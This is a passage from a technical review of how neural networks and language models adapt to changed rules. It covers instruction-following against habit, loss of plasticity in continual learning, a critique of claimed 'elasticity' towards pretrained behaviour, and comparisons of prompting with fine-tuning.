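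These scores measure only formatting, and a method of reasoning may be harder for a model to change than its use of bulleted lists. Gao and colleagues also recorded only one unrestricted answer to each question, so some of the "habits" may have appeared in that answer by chance. Still, the small 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model almost always gave the usual answer when told not to, while a 27-billion-parameter model that could reason first was only slightly worse at requirements that went against its habit.

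Qwen3.5-9B did better when told to list the requirements, plan a minimal structure, leave out anything the user hadn't requested and check its answer before replying. The share of instructions it followed completely rose from 52.8% to 65.2%. Its combined score for overriding habits rose less, from 40.3% to 46.1%.

### Rules that have to survive a distraction

In all these tests, the rule is in the prompt immediately before the task. An assistant in a long conversation may have to apply a rule that the user stated many messages ago, or one that nobody ever stated. *IMPLICITMEMBENCH* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models in both situations, none newer than 2025.

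In the tests with stated rules, a model saw a new procedure with one to three examples. Some procedures reversed a familiar convention; for example, a file-copying tool took the destination before the source. After 10 to 15 turns of related but misleading conversation, the model had to use the procedure correctly on its first attempt, without a reminder. The best models succeeded on 76% to 77% of these tasks. The five best models overall averaged 93.8% when the rule concerned surface format but only 60.0% when they had to combine several rules.

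The model had to learn the unstated rules from what happened, such as a tool failing repeatedly whenever a certain keyword appeared or a user seeming confused by technical terms. After a short change of subject, the keyword or the confused user returned, and the researchers checked whether the model's first response had changed. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, at 69.7%, and GPT-5 scored 64.0%.

Models succeeded on 17.6% of tasks in which they had to stop doing something, compared with 75.0% of tasks in which they had to adopt a preference. They switched to a preferred directory 72% of the time but avoided jargon after signs of confusion only 4% of the time. Qin and colleagues take this as evidence that models learn much better from positive experiences than from negative ones.

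That may be true, but the two groups contain different tasks. A failed directory gives an obvious error, while a confused user leaves the model to guess what caused the confusion and what to do about it. A model that keeps using jargon may never have inferred that it should stop, in which case it isn't failing to override a habit. Telling some of the models the rule at the start and comparing them with the rest would separate these explanations.

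The overall scores, none of which exceeds 66%, are also lower than they should be for this purpose because they include a third measure, of how strongly an earlier passage influences the theme of later creative writing. The best models score around 50 on this measure, and its scoring guide stops at 95. Without it, DeepSeek-R1 would average 73.0% and GPT-5 69.7%. The five doctoral students in the human comparison made no mistakes, but they are a small sample and share the same background.

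### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, gives models no instructions. A model enters an unfamiliar, game-like environment and has to work out what the controls do and what the goal is by trying actions and watching the results. People can solve all of the environments.

The score depends on how efficiently the model uses its actions as well as on whether it finishes, so a model that presses every button until something works will do badly. The benchmark therefore measures learning speed, as does counting the trials a system needs to recover from reversed controls. A reader can't tell from a low score alone whether the model discovered the goal slowly or never discovered it.

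Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model at the release, 0.50%, according to the April revision of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In July the foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. On 3 September, according to the foundation's post *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes each new observation to the model and sends the model's actions back to the test.

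On the same day, the foundation also published a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, using a different harness. The foundation compares models with its standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models. The other, which it calls the Provider Adapter harness, includes features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the information available to it at each step. As The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026), the higher score does not represent further progress by the model. The appropriate score to compare with Claude Opus 5's 30.16% is 62.7%.

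Better records of earlier moves could plausibly explain the 37-point gap, because a player who forgets what a button does has to spend actions finding out again. If so, GPT-6 Astra could work out most of the rules under either harness but made better use of what it learned under one of them. As with GPT-4 and the shuffled alphabet, part of the apparent limit on the model's reasoning came from the tools around it.

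Learning an unfamiliar game is different from overriding a habit. The environments in ARC-AGI-3 are meant to be new to the model, so it usually has no previously correct response to override. It does bring expectations from training, such as which way an "up" button should move things, and some of these may be wrong. But the overall score doesn't separate actions wasted on wrong expectations from those needed to explore any new game.

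Researchers could test how a model adapts to reversed controls by letting it master one of these games, reversing the controls without warning, and counting the actions it needs to recover. They could compare this with a model that starts the game with the controls already reversed. If the experienced model needed more actions, that would mean its earlier learning had slowed it down, as A2C's did in the mirrored version of Catch. The closest existing evidence for recent models is probably Ye's experiment with changing tools.

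Games also give immediate feedback, which most tests of unusual instructions do not. A player who assumes that a button moves left finds out at once if it moves right. A model that adds in base 10 when the user asked for base 9 gets no such feedback, because an answer like 89 looks fine. A model could therefore be excellent at discovering the rules of a game and still fall back on habit when it has only an instruction to go by.

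## Repeated changes: forgetting, relearning and loss of plasticity

Most of the systems described so far had to adapt to a single change. When changes keep coming, a network can lose an old mapping (forgetting), relearn it unusually fast when it returns (savings), or become slower at learning any mapping (loss of plasticity). A falling accuracy curve alone does not show which of these effects is occurring.

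Forgetting is again the fall in accuracy on an old mapping, and savings are 1 − n₂/n₁, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples the network needs to learn that mapping and later to relearn it. Measuring loss of plasticity requires a comparison with a freshly initialised network. If the trained network needs n_new examples to learn a mapping it has never seen, and the fresh one needs n_fresh, then

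loss of plasticity = n_new/n_fresh − 1

The table gives four invented networks for which n₁ and n_fresh are both 1,000.

| Network | Accuracy on old mapping | n₂ | n_new | Forgetting | Savings | Loss of plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% → 10% | 100 | 1,000 | 80 points | 0.9 | 0 |
| Q | 90% → 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 80 points | 0 | 0 |
| R | 90% → 90% | 0 | 4,000 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| S | 90% → 10% | 1,000 | 4,000 | 80 points | 0 | 3 |

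P and Q forget equally, but only P keeps something that helps it relearn. R forgets nothing but can hardly learn anything new. S appears to have no savings, yet it relearns the old mapping four times faster than it learns a new one. Its loss of plasticity hides its savings. A fairer test for a long-trained network would therefore compare n₂ with n_new.

Savings, the faster relearning of something learned before, have received less attention than forgetting or loss of plasticity. *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Elsayed and Mahmood, 2024) cites earlier research in which networks relearned recurring tasks with little gain over learning from scratch. Sandlin, by contrast, benefited from his earlier learning when he returned to an ordinary bicycle.

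### Eight hundred pixel permutations

The best-known evidence for loss of plasticity comes from Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*. They trained a network on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, one at a time, then permuted the pixels and went through the images again, for up to 800 permutations. The network received no signal when the permutation changed. It was fully connected, with three hidden layers of 2,000 units each, so an ideal learner would need to change only the first layer each time.

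For each task, the researchers recorded the share of images that the network classified correctly, counting from the first image. This share is higher when the network learns faster, and forgetting earlier permutations doesn't lower it. The tasks are equally hard for a fresh network, because its random starting weights are drawn the same way for every pixel. Any downward trend across tasks must therefore come from the network's earlier training.

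Accuracy rose over the first tasks and then fell steadily for the rest of the sequence. The rise suggests that something useful carried over at first, perhaps in the later layers. In a shorter test of 150 tasks, accuracy fell most in networks with 100 units per layer, but it also fell somewhat in networks with 10,000. The decline occurred whether the permutation changed every 10,000, 100,000 or one million images.

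A second experiment used photographs from ImageNet. In each task, the network learned to tell two classes apart by training on 1,200 images, 250 times each, and then moved on to a new pair of classes. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a linear network achieves. With a step size of 0.01, the largest shown, the network did best on the first two tasks but eventually fell below the linear network. With smaller steps, it improved for a while before declining, and finished only slightly above the linear network. The researchers reset the last layer's weights to zero at every change of task, so the damage must have been in the earlier layers.

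Neither experiment included a fresh network for comparison at each stage. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) added one in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, the *Nature* version of this research. They taught a larger network 100 image classes, five at a time, while continuing to train it on the old ones. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes, but after 40 classes it began to fall behind, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

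### Inactive units, large weights and repetitive features

Dohare and colleagues found three changes inside the networks as their performance declined. The first was an increase in dead units, which output zero for every image. Gradient descent can't revive these units, just as it couldn't repair the one-unit network with swapped wires. With a step size of 0.01, up to 25% of the units were dead after 800 tasks.

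The weights also grew. A step of a given size changes a large weight proportionally less than a small one, and large weights can make training unstable.

Finally, the hidden units' outputs became less varied. The researchers measured this with the effective rank. Take the outputs of one layer for 2,000 images and compute the singular values σ_k, which describe how strongly the outputs extend in each independent direction. Divide each by their sum to get shares p_k. The effective rank is then

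exp(−Σ_k p_k log p_k)

If four directions have equal shares, the effective rank is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 1.2, and most of the units are close to redundant.

None of these measures alone explains the decline. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, reduced the decline even though it increased the number of dead units and lowered the effective rank. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, left all three measures about the same as in ordinary training but made the decline worse. Adam, one of the most widely used training algorithms, caused the steepest decline. Shrink-and-perturb, which shrinks all the weights slightly and adds random noise at every step, was the most effective existing method. It almost eliminated the decline but worked only within a narrow range of settings.

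### Replacing little-used units

Ordinary training starts from small random weights, but it supplies them only once. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps supplying them. After each example it takes these steps:

1. It updates all the weights by ordinary gradient descent.
2. It gives each hidden unit a score, |h − h̄| × (sum of outgoing weights) / (sum of incoming weights), where h is the unit's output, h̄ is its running average, and both sums ignore signs. It then updates the unit's utility u, a running average of this score: u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × score.
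3. It exempts any unit that has had fewer than about 100 updates since it was last replaced.
4. It selects a small fraction ρ of the remaining units in each layer, choosing those with the lowest utility.
5. It adds each selected unit's average contribution to the biases (constant terms) of the units that received its output. It then draws new random incoming weights for the unit and sets its outgoing weights, utility and age to zero.

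The score is high when a unit's output varies, its outgoing weights are large, and its incoming weights are small enough to change easily. A unit scores 0.25 if its output differs from its average by 0.5, its outgoing weights add up to 2, and its incoming weights add up to 4. A dead unit scores zero, and so does a unit that always outputs 3, because a constant could replace it.

Setting the outgoing weights to zero prevents a new unit from disturbing what the network already does. But it also gives the unit a utility of zero, so without the exemption in step 3 the algorithm would immediately replace it.

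With ρ = 0.0001 and 2,000 units per layer, the algorithm replaces one unit in each layer every five images. Over 60,000 images, that comes to 12,000 replacements per layer, six times the number of units. Many of the units removed are presumably recent replacements that never became useful.

On the pixel permutations, continual backpropagation was the only method tested whose accuracy did not decline. It left almost no dead units and kept the weights small. On the pairs of photographs, its accuracy was higher on the 5,000th task than on the first. With a simulated walking robot, however, Dohare and colleagues had to add slight L2 regularisation because the results otherwise depended heavily on the settings.

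The *Nature* article concludes that only methods that keep adding random variation maintain plasticity indefinitely, but its own results are less clear-cut. With L2 regularisation, which adds no randomness, the network kept improving on the photographs for at least 5,000 tasks. Random variation made more difference on the pixel permutations, where L2 regularisation only slowed the decline.

Continual backpropagation also does nothing to protect old mappings. A unit with low utility today may have been necessary for an earlier mapping, so replacing it could reduce the network's savings if that mapping returned. The experiments did not test this because they never returned to an old task.

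### When only the labels change

Elsayed and Mahmood used two kinds of task change to separate forgetting from loss of plasticity. Permuting the pixels makes most of a network's first-layer features useless, so the network should overwrite them, while permuting the labels leaves the features as useful as before.

They define a network's plasticity on one example as the share of the loss that a single update removes:

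p = max(1 − L_after/L_before, 0)

An update that lowers the loss from 2 to 1.5 has a plasticity of 0.25. Loss of plasticity is the average plasticity early in training minus the average plasticity late in training. The measure of forgetting is the average accuracy on the first tasks minus the average accuracy on the last ones.

This second measure is confusing because Dohare and colleagues treat the same fall in accuracy on new tasks as loss of plasticity. Elsayed and Mahmood reason that when old features remain useful, a network that keeps them should do better on each successive task, so a network that doesn't improve must be losing and relearning them. The inference is reasonable for permuted labels, but the measure doesn't involve testing the network on an old mapping.

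In one experiment, a convolutional network was trained on a million CIFAR-10 photographs, one at a time, and the ten labels were shuffled every 2,500 images. With AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights, accuracy never rose far above 40%. It kept improving with methods that protect important weights. Most methods showed no loss of plasticity by the first measure, so the main problem was forgetting.

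A likely cause is that the last layer produces large errors just after the labels change, and to reduce them, training also adjusts the earlier layers, which can damage features that did not need to change.

On EMNIST, which has 47 classes of letters and digits, most methods also lost plasticity. Elsayed and Mahmood suggest this is because a class rarely keeps its old label. A random permutation leaves a given class's label unchanged about 2% of the time with 47 labels, compared with 10% with ten.

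Their own method, UPGD, addresses both problems. It estimates each weight's utility, meaning how much the loss would rise if the weight were zero, and scales this to a number U between 0 and 1. Each update is then

w ← w − η(g + ξ)(1 − U)

where g is the slope of the loss and ξ is random noise. Useful weights change little, while useless ones receive larger updates and more noise. The protection is mild in practice. With the scaling function that Elsayed and Mahmood use, the most useful weight still moves at about 27% of full speed, and a weight with zero utility at 50%. Even so, UPGD was among the best methods on both permuted pixels and permuted labels.

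### Does the change have to be abrupt?

In all of these experiments, one mapping replaces another instantly. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) points out that many real changes are slower. For example, the word "sick" gradually acquired a positive meaning while keeping its old one.

Their clearest test used digit images with random labels, which the network had to memorise. When the labels changed abruptly between tasks, training accuracy fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks. In the gradual version, the researchers blended the old labels into a uniform mixture of all ten, then blended that mixture into the new labels. Accuracy still declined with a blending step of 0.5, though less. With a step of 0.02, it stayed nearly perfect apart from a minor loss after task 35.

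Liu and Mou offer a proof that gradient descent can follow a minimum of the loss that moves in small enough steps. The proof assumes that each new loss function is the old one with a small, invertible linear change applied to the weights. It doesn't cover this experiment, because blending the labels raises the lowest achievable loss, and a linear change of that kind can't alter it. A simpler explanation may be that training on the uniform mixture makes the network stop giving its old answers confidently before it has to learn new ones.

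The results therefore show that abruptness can make the loss of plasticity much worse, at least for memorised labels. They provide less evidence about permuted pixels, where accuracy after abrupt changes fell by only about 10 points over 100 tasks and several existing remedies prevented most of the decline. Some changes, such as reversing a motor's wiring, are abrupt by nature. A designer with data from before and after such a change could still mix the two during retraining, which also worked well in Liu and Mou's tests.

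Abrupt change does not seem to be necessary either. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models with 5 to 314 million weights, not counting embeddings, on eight languages in turn, using five billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on a ninth language, Vietnamese, and measured how quickly its loss fell.

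All the models eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest got worse from the first cycle on, and the model with 83 million weights began to get worse after the seventh, at about 280 billion tokens. Before they declined, the larger models had benefited from training on other languages, by more than 1.5% in the largest. Doubling a model's size less than doubled how long it trained before declining.

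Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found loss of plasticity when the mixture of languages stayed constant throughout training. This is the strongest evidence that abrupt change is not the only cause. But the models are very small by current standards and the effects can be slight, so it is unclear how much this matters for a large commercial model.

### Are language models elastic?

Loss of plasticity makes new behaviour harder to learn. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) claims that language models have a different property, elasticity, which means that a fine-tuned model returns towards its pretrained behaviour more easily than it moved away from it.

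To test this, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on three equal portions of a dataset and saved it after each one, giving models 1, 2 and 3. They collected each model's answers to a separate set of prompts. They then trained earlier models on later models' answers (forward) and later models on earlier models' answers (backward), and compared the training losses. The table gives averages over three Llama models, with the backward loss first.

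| Fine-tuning data | Models 1 and 2 | Models 2 and 3 | Models 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.197 / 0.218 | 0.212 / 0.259 | 0.195 / 0.243 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.191 / 0.205 | 0.179 / 0.184 | 0.208 / 0.262 |
| BeaverTails | 0.242 / 0.247 | 0.233 / 0.248 | 0.253 / 0.273 |

The backward loss was lower in all 27 individual comparisons, though sometimes only slightly (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). This consistency does not establish a special pull towards pretraining. Model 2 started as model 1, so the backward direction is relearning, and ordinary savings would produce the same result. The two directions also use different target texts, and one model's answers may be more predictable than another's.

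Ji and colleagues explain elasticity through data compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because a token with probability p needs about −log₂ p bits. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, so it does best overall by favouring the largest dataset. They consider a large pretraining set D₁, a small fine-tuning set D₂ and an even smaller set of new data. As the new data grow, the theorem has the model's fit to D₂ worsening faster than its fit to D₁ by a factor of roughly

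k = |D₁| / |D₂|

They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer one stretches less under the same force. If a model has seen a trillion tokens in pretraining and ten million in fine-tuning, the ratio of the two, k, is 100,000.

Data volume can be only part of the explanation. The theorem treats the model as if it had compressed all its data together, weighting each dataset by its size. Fine-tuning on ten million tokens, 0.001% of the total, would then hardly affect the model. Fine-tuning works because gradient descent gives recent data far more influence than its share, and the theorem doesn't account for the order of training.

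The sentiment experiment creates a second difficulty. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned two models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. After each stage, the models continued the openings of reviews, and a classifier counted the positive continuations. The models that had seen more positive reviews started higher, but they fell faster and ended lower. If volume were decisive, they should have fallen more slowly and ended higher, because ten times as many positive reviews makes k ten times smaller.

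One possible explanation is that a model trained on 10,000 positive reviews also learns how reviews are written, so it may then need to change only the sentiment. The experiment also can't distinguish returning to pretrained behaviour from learning to write negative reviews, because training on negative reviews encourages both. Fine-tuning on unrelated text would be a better test.

Two further experiments fit the volume argument better. The initial fall was faster in larger models and in versions of one small model with more pretraining. But pretraining ranged only from 2 to 3 trillion tokens, and longer training changes a network in other ways. Volume may contribute to elasticity, but these experiments do not isolate its effect.

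### Adapting without changing the trained weights

If repeated weight updates cause loss of plasticity, a system might stay plastic by learning each new mapping outside its trained weights. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning*, gave a transformer the 100 most recent images and their labels as part of its input. The network reads this buffer every time it classifies an image, whereas DQN's replay buffer supplies old experience for further training.

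Across 7,000 pixel permutations, the performance of an ordinary network with about eight million weights declined steadily, while a transformer with about 70,000 weights kept improving. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the reason is in-context learning. The transformer may have learned a general procedure for working out a mapping from examples, which would work for every permutation without further changes to its weights.

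The comparison changes both the architecture and the memory, because Wang and colleagues did not test a transformer without the buffer. On two simpler problems, an ordinary network with the buffer failed to learn at all, which suggests that the buffer isn't sufficient, but they did not run that network on the images. The task was also much easier than the one Dohare and colleagues used, since the images had only 49 pixels and a permutation takes about 209 bits to specify instead of 6,400. The result shows that a network can cope with thousands of changes without special treatment of its weights. It doesn't overturn the findings about networks that have no such memory, and the language models trained on eight languages show that transformers can be affected too.

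A network can also keep its memory in the connections themselves. Miconi (2016), in *Learning to learn with backpropagation of Hebbian plasticity*, gave connections a fixed part and a part that changes during use. The changing part follows the Hebbian principle that a connection strengthens when the units at its two ends are active together. For input x and output y, each connection keeps a trace H:

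H ← (1 − γ)H + γxy

The connection's strength at any moment is w + αH, and γ sets how fast the trace H changes. Gradient descent trains w and α over many short episodes, but within an episode only H changes.

In each episode, Miconi showed the network two random patterns, each once with its label, and then tested it on them without labels. Halfway through, he swapped the labels and showed each pattern once more with its new label. The trained networks learned the reversal from that single presentation of each pattern.

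All of them did so with negative values of α on the connections from the patterns. When Miconi allowed only positive values, the networks could still learn the first labels but not the reversal. In a simplified connection with x = 1, w = 0 and γ = 0.1, where a label forces the output to +1 or −1, the first labelled presentation sets H to 0.1. Each unlabelled presentation then produces an output of αH, which multiplies H by 0.9 + 0.1α.

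If α = 2, H grows by 10% each time and reaches 0.146 after four presentations. The reversed label then changes it to 0.9 × 0.146 − 0.1 = 0.032, which still has the old sign. If α = −2, H shrinks by 30% each time and reaches 0.024. The reversed label then changes it to −0.078, because the old association has faded enough for one example to overturn it. A negative α makes the unit respond with the opposite sign, but the next layer can correct for that.

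As with meta-mapping, the networks reverse quickly because they practised reversals in training. The swap always came at the same point in an episode, so training may have tuned the fading to that timing, and the old association might still have been too strong if the swap had come much earlier. Miconi also reset every trace to zero between episodes, so the networks never went through a long, unbroken series of reversals like the sequence of 800 permutations.

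## Prompts against weight updates: which adapts better, and when

A user with fifty examples of a new convention can put them in a language model's prompt or fine-tune the model on them. Studies comparing the two methods have reached conflicting results. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, attribute the conflict to unequal conditions. Some studies gave one method a larger model or more examples than the other, and some fine-tuned for only one or a few passes through the data, which can leave training unfinished.

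A fair comparison uses the same model and examples for both methods and puts similar effort into tuning each. That means trying several learning rates and numbers of passes when fine-tuning, and different numbers of examples and perhaps different instructions when prompting. The test must also measure the same thing for both. If a scoring program accepts only one answer format, for example, a fine-tuned model may win just because it has learned the format.

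Fine-tuning requires extra computation up front, while prompting with examples adds computation to every question. Suppose a user has 100 examples of 50 tokens each. Putting them in the prompt adds 5,000 tokens to every question. Fine-tuning for ten passes processes 50,000 tokens, and training takes roughly three times as much computation per token as reading, so it uses about as much computation as reading the examples 30 times. Fine-tuning therefore uses less computation in total after about 30 questions, or after about 450 if the user has to try 15 settings to find a good one. A provider can raise these thresholds by processing the prompt examples once and reusing the result.

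The methods also differ in how long their effects last. Deleting the examples from a prompt restores the old behaviour exactly, whereas undoing fine-tuning requires a saved copy of the old weights. Fine-tuning can also damage other abilities, as the last section described. A prompt can interfere with other tasks too, but only while it is in use.

### Between 10 and 100 examples

*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* compares prompting, fine-tuning and a combination of the two on 23 difficult language tasks, using Google's Gemma-2 models. In the combined method, each training text consists of several earlier examples followed by a new one, and the model's test prompts also include examples. Fine-tuning therefore trains the model to learn the task from examples while also adapting its weights to the task.

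The table gives average accuracy in percent. Most tasks had 150 examples for training, and the prompts held at most 100.

| Model | Examples available | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 30 | 37.2 | 27.3 | 55.3 |
| 2B | 150 | 37.6 | 50.7 | 67.5 |
| 9B | 30 | 57.1 | 52.8 | 68.7 |
| 9B | 150 | 56.6 | 69.7 | 78.7 |
| 27B | 30 | 64.6 | 62.6 | 72.3 |
| 27B | 150 | 64.2 | 72.6 | 81.8 |

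Prompting barely improved with the extra examples, while fine-tuning gained 10 to 23 points and overtook it. On individual tasks, methods that include fine-tuning often began to score highest with between 10 and 100 examples. The combined method scored highest in every row. With 150 examples, it also raised the 27-billion-parameter model's score above that of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much stronger model that scored 76.6% with prompting alone.

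The point at which fine-tuning overtakes prompting depends on how the fine-tuning is done. When the researchers used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the whole network, the 9B model's fine-tuning score with 30 examples rose from 52.8% to 59.1%, slightly above its prompting score. Using the same learning rate and number of training passes for every task, instead of choosing them separately, lowered the model's fine-tuning score with 150 examples from 69.7% to 60.2%, while the combined method's score fell by only a point.

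Fine-tuning had its largest advantage on a task that requires an exact procedure. The model reads 20 zeros and ones and says at each digit whether the number of ones so far is even or odd. The 27B model got barely 2% of the strings entirely right with 300 examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning reached 100% with about 100 examples, and the combined method needed only about 30. In translation from Kurdish or Bemba into English, however, fine-tuning did slightly worse than prompting. The researchers suspect that the models already had most of the necessary skill and that training disrupted it.

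These prompts contained examples but no instructions. The results therefore don't show how prompting would compare when the user can simply describe the task.

### Learning an invented language

A model may already have seen a public test during training, so it is hard to tell how much it learned from the examples it is given. Ghosh and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing languages. Each has a small alphabet and a grammar that generates strings at random. In one grammar, a symbol becomes "9 8 7" or "8 7" with equal probability, another becomes "3 1" or "1 2 3", and higher-level rules determine how these pieces fit together. The models saw sample strings without any explanation.

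The researchers tested 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights. To check what a model had learned, they compared the probabilities it gave to new grammatical strings and to strings with a single error. Their score, the AUC, is the chance that the model gives a random grammatical string a higher probability than a random ungrammatical one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect. The probabilities of grammatical strings alone would be misleading, because a model can get better at predicting correct and incorrect strings at the same time.

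Every model scored above 0.99 when fine-tuned on enough strings, such as 512. Prompting scores varied much more, with averages from 0.59 for the Llama-3 models to 0.78 for the Qwen and Mistral models when the prompt held up to 32 examples. With the same number of examples, fine-tuning beat prompting in most models, but prompting came close in three of them, including Mistral-7B.

The advantage disappeared when the researchers tested the models on altered grammars without giving them new examples. Both methods scored well after one rule changed, but neither did after further changes. The test measures whether knowledge of one grammar carries over to another, not how quickly a model learns the altered rules.

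Ghosh and colleagues also kept the grammar the same and replaced its digits with Latin letters or with tokens that a model had barely seen in training. Performance fell more with prompting than with fine-tuning, particularly for the rare tokens. Each version was a new language to the model rather than a remapping of one it knew, but the result still suggests that in-context learning depends on the symbols as well as the rule. A user who invents labels for a new convention may therefore do better with common words than with obscure codes.

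The comparison did not equalise computation. The researchers chose the best number of training passes but did not search widely over learning rates. A wider search would presumably help fine-tuning, which was already ahead.

### Eight methods and four kinds of change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares a wider range of methods over a sequence of changes. Most experiments use Qwen3-8B with written reasoning switched off.

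| Method | How it adapts the model |
|---|---|
| GEPA | Rewrites the prompt's instructions after criticism of earlier attempts |
| ACE | Keeps a playbook of written advice in the prompt |
| SFT | Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers |
| SDFT | Fine-tuning that also keeps the model close to its previous version |
| GRPO | Reinforcement learning on groups of attempts |
| SDPO | Trains the model to prefer its better answers to its worse ones |
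| Cartridges | Trains a compact substitute for a long prompt and freezes the weights |
| In-place TTT | Adjusts some weights while reading an input, then resets them |

The first kind of change was a new subject. The model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, then biology. SDFT was the best method and the only one to finish at or above the original model's score on all three subjects. GEPA gained almost 40 points during the finance stage but lost nearly all of them during the biology stage.

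GEPA's loss partly reflects the test's design. The test carried a single prompt from one stage to the next, so rewriting the prompt for biology removed the advice on finance. A user who had saved the finance prompt could restore it immediately. The scoring also gave zero to any answer in the wrong format, and each subject had its own format. Some of the apparent forgetting may therefore have been loss of the finance answer format, not of knowledge about finance.

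In the second test, facts in Wikipedia changed from month to month. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts but got worse on stable ones. Its lead may be inflated, because its optimiser was rewarded for performance on a validation set of changed facts and the paper lists no separate test set. GRPO gave the best balance, averaging 1.6 points above the original model on changed facts without a matching loss on stable ones.

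SDFT's score on stable facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, and the researchers concluded that this kind of training corrupts facts that should not change. However, in an appendix they repeated the test without trivial edits, such as reformatted lists, and gave partial credit. In that version, SDFT neither learned the changed facts nor harmed the stable ones. GRPO and SDPO both reached about 0.22 on the last set of changes, against 0.17 for the original model, which is a small gain on a 50-question test.

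To test gradual change, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the following 30 days. SDFT and Cartridges did best on future years. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, but by then the only future year left was 2020, with 50 test reports. The 95% confidence interval for 62% accuracy on 50 reports is roughly 49% to 75%, so this could be chance. GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse on future years, probably because they learned patterns that were mostly noise.

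Both approaches helped in the last test, but the results don't show which is better because the models differed and learned from different sources. Agents carried out chains of actions in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. ACE raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on a stronger agent's successful runs raised its success from 0% to 40.0%.

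The researchers conclude that prompting alone is not enough in most of these settings. But the short training also limits what the study can show about ordinary fine-tuning. In the three tests that used Qwen3-8B throughout, each stage had one pass through 500 examples, or about 16 updates. The best settings in the Gemma-2 experiments used 10 to 15 passes, and a single pass is one of the shortcuts that Ghosh and colleagues criticise.

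### What limits a prompt and what limits the weights

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, use information theory to work out when each method must win. They measure a prediction by the number of bits needed to encode the right answer, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave it. Learning from examples is worth the number of bits it saves on new questions. On average, for both prompting and fine-tuning,

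bits saved = information stored + prior repair − decoding loss

The stored information is what the model's memory of the examples contains about the answer. Prior repair is the improvement from correcting the model's general expectations. Decoding loss is how much worse the model does when it fails to use what the memory contains.

Suppose that half of a model's users swap the labels "positive" and "negative". The model classifies reviews perfectly but initially assigns a 99.9% probability to any given user not having swapped them. Its loss on the right label is then about 10 bits for a user who has swapped them and almost zero for one who hasn't, or 5 bits on average. A few labelled examples could bring this average close to zero. Of the 5 bits removed, 1 is stored information about which convention the user follows. The other 4 are prior repair, because a model that considered both conventions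 equally likely would already have a loss of only 1 bit per answer. Many of the models that saw flipped labels in the tests described earlier ended up near chance. In these terms, they had corrected their prior but had not used the 1 bit that identified which convention applied.

A prompt can't provide more information about the answer than the examples in its window contain, and fine-tuning can't store more than the trainable weights can hold, which is the number of weights times the bits in each. Adding the prior repair to either limit gives the most bits that method could save. If one method saves more bits than the other's maximum, it must be the better of the two.

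To test this, Chlon and Huang trained a small transformer to learn simple regression problems from examples in its context. They let it read only the last 8 or 16 examples, and compared this with fine-tuning on up to 1,024. Fine-tuning saved 0.9 bits with 32 examples and 10.7 with 1,024, close to the maximum possible of 11.5. It overtook prompting at 128 examples when the window held 8, and at 256 when the window held 16, and at those points it was guaranteed to do better. When all the examples fitted in the window, fine-tuning made predictions worse, and prompting did better by 2.7 to 7.0 bits. Other models may benefit less from a prompt, because this network had been built to learn from its context.

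The limit on how much the weights can store rarely matters for full fine-tuning. A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each can store 128 billion bits, far more than most users' examples contain. In the transformer experiment, the guarantee for prompting applied when it was compared with add-ons that could store only two or four bits. In all, 25 of the 64 comparisons produced a guarantee, and every guarantee was correct. The other 39 could be settled only by measuring both methods.

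A model also does not necessarily use everything that fits in its prompt. Chlon and Huang gave GPT-2 four passages that fit easily in its context window, but it predicted new passages better when it was fine-tuned on those four instead, by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token. Its predictions from the prompt must therefore have been at least that much worse than the best the prompt allowed.

The guarantees assume that the examples and the questions come from the same task, which is not true if the prompt still contains examples from before a reversal. They also assume that the memory is built before the question arrives, so they do not cover a system that looks up relevant records after reading the question. They require exact amounts of information, which researchers know only for data they have designed. The bits saved measure performance on one task and do not account for computation or damage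 to other abilities.

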